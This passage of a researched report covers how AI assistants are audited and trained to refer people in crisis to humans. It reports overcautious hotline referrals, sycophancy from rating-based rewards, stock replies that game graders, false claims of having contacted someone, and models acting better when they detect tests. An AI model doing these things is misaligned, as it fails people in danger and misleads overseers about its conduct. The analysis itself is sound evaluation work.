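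Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 conversations from this gap, which covers about a third of the conversations in which the models recognised a crisis. Most still offered some route to human help, though often a generic one where the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step. In 18% of the sample, the final reply offered no route, and in 5.5%, none of the replies did. If the sample is representative, about 6% of all conversations in which the models recognised a crisis ended with a reply that offered no route to a person, and about 2% never offered one.

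Some of the 18% may be good replies. DistressBench grades only the last message, so an assistant that gives the 988 number at the start and doesn't repeat it two messages later can lose marks. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several messages, a route to help had appeared earlier but was missing from the last message. A user who has already turned down a hotline might prefer not to be given it again.

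The models often didn't treat these omissions as mistakes. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them their own failed replies beside a clinician's reply that met the missing criterion, and asked which message was better. When given the criterion's wording, the models could usually tell which reply met it, but they still tended to prefer their own. When the missing item was a resource, the models defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their explanations. The study can't show whether the models or the clinicians had better judgement, but it suggests that most of the omissions aren't due to a lack of ability.

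### What a refusal test would miss

Many older safety tests check only whether a model refused a dangerous request or produced something harmful. A reply that comforts a suicidal user but doesn't direct them to a human would pass because it says nothing harmful, so these tests can't detect the recognition-action gap.

An empty reply would also pass. In DistressBench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned nothing in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter between the model and the testers. The filter blocked 34.2% of replies to users whose agitation was building, but only 0.8% of replies to users planning a suicide. The newer Fable 5.1 returned nothing in 1.7% of attempts. It scored slightly higher than Fable 5 overall, but slightly lower on the conversations that both models answered. A company that looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the newer model gave better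 crisis support.

Refusal tests can also reward an assistant for being unhelpful. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They used 30 published questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk, and counted how often each chatbot answered directly. Ash did so 11% of the time, and three versions of GPT-5 did so 54% to 68% of the time. The paper treats the lower figure as safer, and by that measure a chatbot that sent everyone to a hotline would count as safest. On the questions that clinicians considered very low risk, Ash gave a direct answer only 5% of the time, while the GPT-5 models always did.

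### What the other tests add

In DistressBench, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so the user can't react to a bad reply. In *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays the user instead. The test has 100 fictional users with different levels of suicide risk, including 10 with none, and each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. A simulated user can leave if the conversation isn't helping, and many did so in apparent frustration. An AI judge then answers up to 35 questions about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and stayed within its limits as an AI. Testing one company's model costs about $220, so an operator could repeat the test after every update.

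In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared an earlier version of the judge with six clinicians on 90 conversations. The judge agreed well with the clinicians' consensus, but it missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on which model did the judging. The clinicians found the simulated users' writing style only "somewhat realistic".

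The clinicians' own ratings show a gap similar to the one in DistressBench. In just 1.5% of their ratings, they found that a chatbot had failed to notice a possible risk, but in 53.3% they found that it had failed to check whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. A 988 counsellor has to ask everybody about this. In 15.2%, the clinicians gave the worst grade for guiding users to human care because the chatbot hadn't provided a specific, valid, 24-hour crisis service.

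A third test uses messages that people wrote for other purposes. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues selected 2,046 messages from 12 public collections of mental health text and had five models reply to each one three times. The messages cover suicide, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, drug use and risk-taking. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 very rarely gave harmful replies, while the other three models gave them much more often. All five handled indirect signs of risk badly and relied on formulaic answers. Each conversation had only one user message, so the study can't show what happens when a user refuses to be handed to a human.

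The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and a separate set about eating disorders. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the six models Mpathic tested did fairly well when the risk was explicit, but most struggled with subtler signs, and their advice tended to get worse as conversations went on. All six did worse on eating disorders, where users may present dangerous habits as discipline or fitness. AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems it can fix.

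| Test | Who plays the user | Length | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistressBench | Clinicians, with fixed messages | Mostly one or three user messages | 25, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 |
| VERA-MH | A language model | Up to 30 turns | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 |
| *Between Help and Harm* | Nobody: the messages come from public collections | One message | Five, including GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 Fast |
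| Mpathic's role plays | Clinicians | 10 to 15 turns | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |

Across the tests, chatbots responded better to an open statement than to a hint, and noticing a crisis didn't ensure a complete response. The error rates are out of date because newer models have replaced all those in the last three rows, and the AI companies have updated even the most recent models in DistressBench. An operator can use the tests to decide what to look for, but it has to measure its own assistant's error rate.

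### Building an audit

An audit of handoffs needs cases the assistant should handle itself as well as cases it should hand to a human. DistressBench has almost none of the first kind. The marking scheme calls for some kind of resource in 714 of its 718 conversations, so a model that gave everyone a hotline number would lose very few marks.

Matched pairs, in which one detail changes whether the user needs a human, are the best way to test for both errors. Two users might write "I can't do this any more" about their night shifts. One adds that she has an interview for a day job on Friday, and the other that she has found someone to take her cat for good. A bank could pair a refund just below its bot's limit with one just above it. The assistant should pass a pair only if it handles both cases correctly. If it hands over everyone, it gets half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs.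 Other pairs should change a detail that should make no difference, like the normal lab results that made ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappear.

Long conversations need a similar comparison. In DistressBench, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several messages and 74.2% on single messages, but the longer conversations may have been harder for reasons other than length. Auditors could isolate the effect of length by putting the same disclosure in the second, twentieth or hundredth message of different conversations. The audit should include very long conversations because some failures take time to develop. Rein and colleagues also had testers spend about 40 exchanges trying to lead one older Google model astray. In 18 of 20 attempts, they got at least one serious failure, most often the model going along with the user in a crisis instead of intervening.

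Auditors should grade such a conversation as a whole or by its final reply. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the safety of each reply separately, the clinicians agreed with each other hardly more often than they would have by chance, and the researchers discarded the ratings.

To test how an assistant handles indirect statements, the audit can present the same situation in several ways: the user says that they are thinking about suicide, hints at it, or only describes a change in behaviour. When the user says it plainly, the assistant should ask about their safety and give them a route to help. It may only need to ask the question after a hint, so the grader shouldn't penalise an assistant for asking before it refers the user to help.

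Tests should vary language and country separately, since a Polish speaker in London needs a British service that can help in Polish. DistressBench and VERA-MH are in English and reflect American users and services. Belli and colleagues warn against translating their test automatically, because a translation can lose the indirect ways people refer to suicide. Clinicians who work in each language should write the cases. Someone should also check whether each number the assistant gives is working, covers the user's area, and is open at the time of the conversation.

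Users who refuse to contact anyone are the hardest to simulate. If the simulated user refuses whatever the assistant writes, a better approach can't score higher. A more useful simulated user would have a hidden reason for refusing, such as fear that the police will come. They would reveal it only if the assistant asked, and would agree to contact someone only if the reply dealt with that fear. The grader could then check whether the assistant found the reason and whether its answer was true.

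An audit must also check what happens after the handoff. Auditors can have test customers contact an operator's bot, then check whether an employee receives each case, how long that takes and whether the notes are accurate. PersonaChatBench gives no credit for a promise unless the agent uses the tool that notifies a manager. In some trials the transfer tool should be broken or missing, and the assistant should then say that it can't connect the user and suggest another route. ChatGPT would have failed such a trial when it told Allan Brooks about a human review it had invented.

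### Was it warranted, and was it done?

The grader in *SCOPE* compares whether a customer service conversation warranted a handoff with whether the agent made one. Under its written rule, a handoff is warranted once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasing the request counts as raising it again, but adding new information doesn't. The test set has 286 conversations in four groups of similar size.

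| | The agent handed over | The agent didn't hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff warranted | 74, correct | 69, missed handoffs |
| Handoff not warranted | 70, needless handoffs | 73, correct |

The groups are similar in size because the researchers wanted to test graders, so the counts don't show how often real agents make each mistake. In an audit of an assistant, the missed handoff rate would be the share of cases warranting a handoff that didn't get one, and the needless handoff rate would be the share of all other cases that did. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between these rates. If 20 of 1,000 customers need a person, a bot that never transfers anyone is 98% accurate but misses all 20.

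The grader also makes mistakes. On this task, GPT-5.4 nano was right 56% of the time when it simply read the policy, little better than chance. When *SCOPE* split the policy into smaller questions and combined the answers with ordinary code, the same model was right 82% of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 91% with the same questions.

Even a grader that is right 91% of the time isn't accurate enough to measure how often a rare failure happens. Suppose an assistant makes the wrong decision in 50 of 1,000 conversations, and the grader is equally accurate on good and bad decisions. It would flag about 46 of the bad decisions, but also about 86 of the good ones. The audit would report a failure rate of 13% when the true rate was 5%. People therefore need to check the flagged conversations and a sample of the others before publishing a rate.

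Repeated requests are easy to count, but experts can disagree about whether a distressed user needs a human. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, pairs of clinicians disagreed 34% of the time about how well a chatbot had guided the user to human care. At least three people should label each case involving a distressed user before the test, without seeing the assistant's reply. If they can't agree, the case is a poor basis for failing an assistant, though their disagreement may mean that the operator's policy is unclear.

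### How much can a clean test prove?

If an assistant's true failure rate were 1%, its chance of handling 300 crisis cases without a failure would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely. So 300 cases without a failure show, with about 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

The general rule is that after n trials with no failures, the upper limit is about 3/n.

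| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

OpenAI estimates that a million or more ChatGPT users show signs of possible suicidal planning each week. If ChatGPT failed to hand off one per cent of them, it would miss at least 10,000 handoffs a week.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the assistant will meet in use. Running ten scenarios 30 times each gives 300 trials but almost no information about an eleventh scenario. It is better to use 300 different scenarios and repeat some of them to measure how much the assistant's answers vary.

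Comparing two versions of an assistant takes even more cases. An auditor would need about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Most operators can't pay clinicians to write that many, so they will need to use simulated users for most of the test and have clinicians check a sample.

### Does the assistant behave differently in a test?

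More trials won't help if the assistant recognises the test and behaves better than usual. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that models sometimes reasoned that they were being tested, and that this made them less likely to break rules covertly. That research studied AI agents carrying out tasks, and the crisis tests described above didn't set out to measure the effect. But there is some reason to worry, because the simulated users aren't fully convincing. In early versions of VERA-MH, they wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely.

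An operator can check whether the assistant behaves differently in tests by applying the same grader to test conversations and to real ones with a similar level of risk. The judge in VERA-MH can already grade real conversations. If the assistant asks about safety in 90% of the tests but in only 60% of comparable real conversations, the tests overstate how often it asks in real use. This could be because the assistant recognised the tests or because the test cases were too easy, and the operator would need to fix the problem in either case.

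### Auditing real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues then audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, from users who had agreed to this use of their data. To protect users, the chatbot can give crisis resources itself, and a separate classifier can show a banner. An AI judge read every conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed those that the judge had flagged but the classifier hadn't. They found three cases of self-harm risk in which the user had received no crisis resources, or 0.38% of the conversations the judge had flagged. They found no such cases of suicide risk.

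This is a much lower failure rate than Ash had in the simulated tests, partly because those tests left out the classifier and used deliberately difficult requests. But it is a minimum, because no clinician saw a conversation if the classifier and the judge both missed the hint. In the second half of the audit, clinicians saw a conversation only if the judge had flagged it in at least three of its four readings, which made subtle cases easier to miss. The audit also checked only whether users received crisis resources, not whether they used them.

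Reading conversations at random isn't a practical alternative. In the earlier example of a detector screening a million users, 75 of the 988,590 people it didn't flag were at risk, so a reviewer would have to check about 13,000 unflagged people to find one at risk. An operator should instead use a second, more sensitive detector to choose most of the conversations for review, and add a small random sample in case both detectors miss the same kinds of cases.

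Logs should record what set off each handoff, what the assistant offered, whether the user accepted and whether a person received the case. A failed transfer like Amy Pollick's at PayPal would then stand out. For transfers, an operator should also measure what happened afterwards:

- how long the customer waited
- whether they had to explain the problem again
- whether the person who answered had the power to solve it
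- whether the customer came back about the same problem within a week
- whether the employee thought the transfer was needed.

The last measure estimates needless handoffs with almost no extra work, because the employee has just dealt with the case. It can't reveal missed handoffs, since those customers never reached an employee.

Outcomes are much harder to measure for a crisis referral. The operator can count taps on a crisis line's number, but it usually can't see whether the user called from another phone or got through. It could ask users when they return, which is also caring, but the results would miss people who don't return. Crisis lines could help by asking callers how they found the number and publishing the totals. Deaths are too rare and too hard to link to a particular conversation to measure one operator's performance.

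### What the SB 243 reports will show

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators to report yearly referral counts. These counts will show whether an operator's system is making any referrals, but not whether the referrals went to the right people.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who needed a referral | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of those, users who got one | 800 | 300 |
| Users who got one without needing it | 200 | 700 |
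| Referrals reported to the state | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed | 200 | 700 |

Both operators would report the same number, although B missed more than three times as many people. A change from one year to the next would be just as hard to interpret. The count could double because the detector improved, the service gained users, or the chatbot started adding a hotline number whenever someone mentioned death. A single user can also inflate the total. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine alone could have added more than 100 referrals.

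An operator could make its report much more informative by adding the number of separate users who received a referral, the number of active users, and the rates of missed and needless handoffs in a sample reviewed by clinicians. None of these figures would identify anyone. To compare operators, the state would also need them all to use the same definition of a case that warrants a referral.

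## How could an assistant be trained to hand over at the right moments?

Once an audit has found missed or needless handoffs, the developer can try to correct them through training, but it first has to decide what the model should have done instead. OpenAI publishes its answers in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its answers in Claude's constitution.

### What the developers' rules require

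OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks its rules by who can change them. Users and operators cannot override the root rules at the top, but they can adjust the defaults lower down. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) keeps this division.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Try to prevent imminent harm and suggest safety precautions, without taking over | Refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk |
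| Self-harm | Tell users they aren't alone, and advise immediate help if the danger is imminent | Follow guidelines for discussing suicide safely |
| Requests the assistant can't fulfil | Be explicit about them | Always be willing to tell the user, even without a reason |
| What an operator can change | Not the root rules on imminent harm and self-harm | The guidelines on suicide, for example for a medical provider, but not the emergency referral |

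Askell and colleagues also say that Claude shouldn't follow an operator's instructions if that would keep users from getting help they urgently need. OpenAI's root rule on self-harm applies even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide, when the context strongly suggests a risk to life.

Less urgent support is easier to change. The February 2025 Model Spec made support in mental health discussions a default that users or operators could override, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi. A user who only wants to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk. The man who wrote "no hotlines" had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks, so Claude could still suggest other people he might talk to.

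OpenAI also treats some referrals as mistakes. In one example, a user on a video call asks whether they are chopping vegetables correctly. OpenAI counts a reply that only recommends professional guidance as an unhelpful refusal. In another example, someone leaves a pan on a lit stove and walks out of view. The assistant should say nothing at first and speak up when dark smoke appears.

Some of the wording is too tentative for an emergency. OpenAI's approved reply to a user who notices a strong smell of gas in the kitchen begins by saying they "might consider leaving the area immediately". Under OpenAI's rule, the model should avoid being prescriptive, which is sensible for most advice. But a model that learned this wording might tell the man with the tight chest that he could consider an ambulance, when he needs to be told clearly to call one.

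Neither company says how probable danger must be before the model should act, but Askell and colleagues suggest a way to think about it. Claude can imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the reply that would work best across all of them. If five of 1,000 people asking the novelist's question about a family after a suicide are in danger, the probability is 0.5%, which is too low to justify adding a hotline number to every answer.

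OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025. In December 2025 it added principles for teenagers, and OpenAI says the model should urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources. In August 2026 it added the section on capabilities and limits. The release notes for these two updates don't list any changes to the rules for adults on emergencies or self-harm.

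Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *SpecEval* (2025) tests how well models follow their own developers' rules.

### From a rule to a reply

The most direct way to teach a rule is with examples. A clinician writes a good reply to the man who has ruled out hotlines, perhaps asking what went wrong when he called and whether he is safe tonight. The developer then trains the model to predict the clinician's words. This teaches the model what a good handoff sounds like, but not when to make one. If every sad user in the examples gets a referral, the model will learn to refer every sad user.

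Developers can also ask people to compare two replies to the same message. They use the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. In the standard method, the scores should satisfy:

probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If three-quarters of raters prefer the reply that asks about safety, its score should be about 1.1 higher. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. The result depends heavily on who the raters are. A clinician and a layperson may prefer different replies, and neither is usually in crisis while choosing.

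The third method is reinforcement learning against a rubric. The assistant writes several replies, a grader scores them against a list of criteria, and training makes the better replies more likely. For the man who has ruled out hotlines, the rubric might be:

- asks whether he is in danger now: 3 points
- asks what went wrong when he called: 2 points
- suggests a person or service he hasn't ruled out: 2 points
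- repeats the hotline number without a new reason: minus 2 points
- claims to have contacted someone when it hasn't: minus 10 points.

This method suits handoffs best because the developer can penalise both kinds of error, and it can be combined with the others. In Anthropic's version of training from written principles, Claude criticises and revises its own replies in light of the constitution (Fortune, 2026).

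### How OpenAI retrained ChatGPT

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress, and it later published the results. Over several months, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped by writing ideal replies, rating the safety of the models' replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, which it used to train the model and measure its progress.

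In the same account, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

| | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by experts | Replies that passed an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
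| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The improvement was large on all three measures, though each measured something different. The experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so the 9% failure rate may not apply to ordinary conversations about suicide. The 65% fall in undesired replies about suicide reflects both the training and other safeguards that OpenAI introduced at about the same time.

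OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, trained the model on it and then measured how often the model showed it. This is a reasonable way to teach a policy, but it can't show whether the policy gets more people to a human. The clinicians also sometimes disagreed about what a good reply was, reaching the same verdict on 71% to 77% of replies.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains in conversations where the danger becomes clear only gradually. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so it is hard to judge how much remains to be fixed. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

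### How the reward sets the threshold

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every outcome. Suppose the model gains 1 point for a needed handoff, loses a points for a needless one, loses b points for a missed one, and gets 0 for correctly handling a case itself. If p is the probability that the case needs a human, the expected scores are:

- p − a(1 − p) for handing over
- −bp for keeping the case.

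Handing over scores better when p − a(1 − p) is greater than −bp, which rearranges to:

p > a / (a + 1 + b)

| Penalty for a needless handoff (a) | Penalty for a missed handoff (b) | Handoff threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0%: always hand over |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 | About 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% |

A developer can accidentally produce the behaviour in the first row by using a rubric that rewards referrals and never penalises needless ones. The assistant then scores best by referring everyone, including the widow writing a eulogy.

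This formula is the earlier cost-benefit rule, where a is the harm of a needless handoff and 1 + b is the benefit of a needed one. Both differ from case to case, so the penalties must too. The penalties in the second row suit a possibly suicidal user who can reach a counsellor, and those in the fourth suit a user with a small billing problem. A model trained on a single pair of penalties would be too reluctant to refer the first user or too eager to transfer the second.

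Asking a question is often the best action. If a = 1, b = 9 and a user has a 5% chance of needing a human, handing over immediately scores −0.90 on average, and keeping the case scores −0.45. If the assistant instead asks first, it loses 0.1 points for the interruption and hands over only if the user says yes. The average score is then about −0.17, assuming that 80% of the users who need a human say yes and 2% of the others do.

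The developer gets this benefit only if the grader scores the whole conversation. If it scores the first reply alone, it may count a sensible question as a missed handoff and teach the model to stop asking.

The mix of training conversations can also shift the threshold. Developers need plenty of crises to train on. Suppose half the training conversations need a human, compared with 0.15% in real use. An ambiguous message in training is then much more likely to come from someone in danger than the same message in real use. A model that learned a 9% threshold from this mix and didn't adjust afterwards would hand over when the true probability was only about 0.015%, or one in 6,700. Developers can prevent this by adding many more ordinary conversations or by giving errors on them more weight.

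### Hotline text that satisfies the grader

If a rubric awards points for "provides crisis resources", the model can earn them with the same paragraph every time. OpenAI's example of a good reply to a suicidal user recommends a trusted person, a professional and a helpline, gives the 988 number, tells users outside the United States to look for local services, and offers to listen. The reply is kind and accurate, but it doesn't ask whether the user is in danger now. A model trained on many replies like this could learn to give nearly the same reply each time.

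The remedy is to grade each conversation with its own rubric, as in DistressBench. The assistant should earn points for help that fits the user and lose them for suggesting a phone number the user has already ruled out. The training set should also include matched pairs of conversations, like those in an audit, so that the same stock paragraph can't score well on both.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. The models in DistressBench could usually recognise a fuller reply once they had read the criterion, so specific rubrics might bring out an ability they already have. That doesn't show that any improvement would carry over to situations the rubrics didn't cover.

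Developers should also check for unnecessary handovers. When OpenAI tested its May 2026 changes on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the extra safety information. But an average over everyday chats could hide a problem for crime writers and grieving users.

### Losing track in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. One cause is that the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies. The Model Spec gives those replies no authority to override its rules, but a model can still imitate them.

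Another cause is that the model may no longer have the relevant part of the conversation. When a conversation is too long for ChatGPT to process, the system leaves some of it out, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant parts. An odd question on Thursday can look innocent if the system has dropped what the user disclosed on Monday.

OpenAI first worked to make its models more reliable in long conversations, partly by using a new set of difficult tests based on real situations. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. However, the chart it published to support this estimate covers requests for instructions for suicide or self-harm. A model can refuse every such request and still stop suggesting that the user talk to someone.

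The second remedy, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, is the "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier signs of danger. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious concern. They can carry a warning from one conversation to the next, which training on single conversations can't do.

In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, which spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI's definition of a safe response includes refusing dangerous details as well as guiding the user to support, so the figures don't show how many more users received a referral.

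The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for accuracy. An inaccurate summary could affect a user's later conversations. If it mistook the novelist's character for the novelist herself, ChatGPT might respond to her next question with unwarranted concern. The assistant should ask her about the summary before acting on it, and she should be able to correct it.

### Unwelcome advice

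Someone who has just confided in a chatbot may not like being told to confide in a person. If the developer rewards replies that users rate highly, the model can learn to stop giving that advice.

Training a model on user ratings can make it too agreeable. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The episode didn't involve handoffs, but a model that flatters users is unlikely to press them to seek help they don't want.

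The simplest countermeasure is to replace immediate user ratings with clinicians' ratings in the reward for conversations about distress. OpenAI's results suggest that training can make a model less likely to encourage emotional reliance. The share of replies that passed its test on this rose from 50% to 97%. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI added a root rule that the model should respect users' ties to other people. In one example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it wants to add to what people give them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

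Clinicians' ratings shouldn't completely replace users' opinions, because a model trained without those opinions may annoy users by repeatedly giving them the same hotline number. A developer could ask users for their opinions again a week later, since the people Tang and colleagues surveyed rated the long-term effects of chatbot refusals more highly than the immediate ones. But a delayed rating would miss people who never came back.

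### Promises the assistant can't keep

A grader that reads only the conversation may give full marks to "I've asked a member of our team to contact you", even if the model asked no one. The model then earns the reward for a handoff it didn't make. Training of this kind would make such false promises more likely, though nobody has shown that it caused the one made to Allan Brooks.

In a similar case in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user is worried about someone lingering outside their home at night, and the assistant replies, "I'm contacting the police for you right now." OpenAI marks the reply as a violation and labels it "Overstepping". That label is right if the assistant can call the police, but if it can't, the more serious problem is that the reply is false and the user may not call for help because of it.

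The grader should therefore check the system's records and reward a transfer only if the assistant used the transfer tool and a person received the case. Training, like an audit, should also include cases where the transfer tool is broken or missing, and should reward the assistant for admitting that it can't transfer the user.

This is practical because PersonaChatBench already checks whether the agent used its tool. OpenAI's announcement of its August 2026 section on capabilities and limits includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how much the new rule has reduced false promises.

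### Trained judgement, a classifier or a fixed rule?

A developer can put the decision in a separate program instead of changing the assistant. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) tests this on software tasks where a small model can pass difficult steps to a larger one. A separate gate estimates the chance that the small model's next action is wrong, using signs such as low confidence, earlier errors and disagreement between repeated attempts. If the chance is too high, the gate sends the step to the larger model. It applies a stricter standard to actions that change something, such as a calendar entry.

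Younesi trained only the gate, so an operator can change its threshold without retraining either language model, which helps when staffing or policies change. In 100 multi-step tasks, the small model succeeded 48% of the time alone and 69% of the time when the gate handed 30% of its actions to a stronger model. Handing over a random 30% of actions gave 60%, and the nine-point difference could be due to chance. Handing work to another model doesn't require the user's consent or keep them waiting in a queue, so these results are weak evidence about handoffs to people.

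A classifier can show a banner or block a reply, but it can't ask the user what they meant. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against its models' safety training. This can stop something dangerous from reaching the user, but if the system puts nothing useful in its place, the user is left without an answer, as with the empty replies in DistressBench.

Using both a trained model and a classifier can reduce missed handoffs. If each misses 10% of the people who need help, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. But if both rely on explicit wording, they will miss many of the same indirect statements, and could together miss close to 10%. Using both can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags a different 1% of the other users, together they wrongly flag 2%.

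OpenAI has used a classifier to pick out conversations that need extra care, and has relied on training to determine what the model says in them. In 2025, its router detected sensitive parts of a conversation and sent them to a slower reasoning model. After the October update, OpenAI said that GPT-5 Instant performed just as well on these questions, and began sending sensitive conversations to it when the user had chosen automatic switching or another model without reasoning.

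Askell and colleagues generally favour judgement over strict rules, but they accept rules when mistakes would have serious consequences, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when people have a reason to manipulate it. Fixed rules therefore suit refund limits, decisions the law reserves for a human, and medical red flags. They work much less well after a user has refused a referral, because the assistant has to find out why the user said "no hotlines" before it can suggest anything better.

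Operators also can't rely on the developer's classifier. Anthropic's crisis banner runs on Claude.ai, but a bank that builds its own bot on Claude gets the model's training without the banner. If a customer writes to that bot about ending their life, the model may be the only thing that responds. Askell and colleagues tell Claude that it needn't be the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and operators have their own safeguards. A small operator may have none for a suicidal customer, so the developer should train the model to ask about safety and give a suitable crisis line even without other safeguards.
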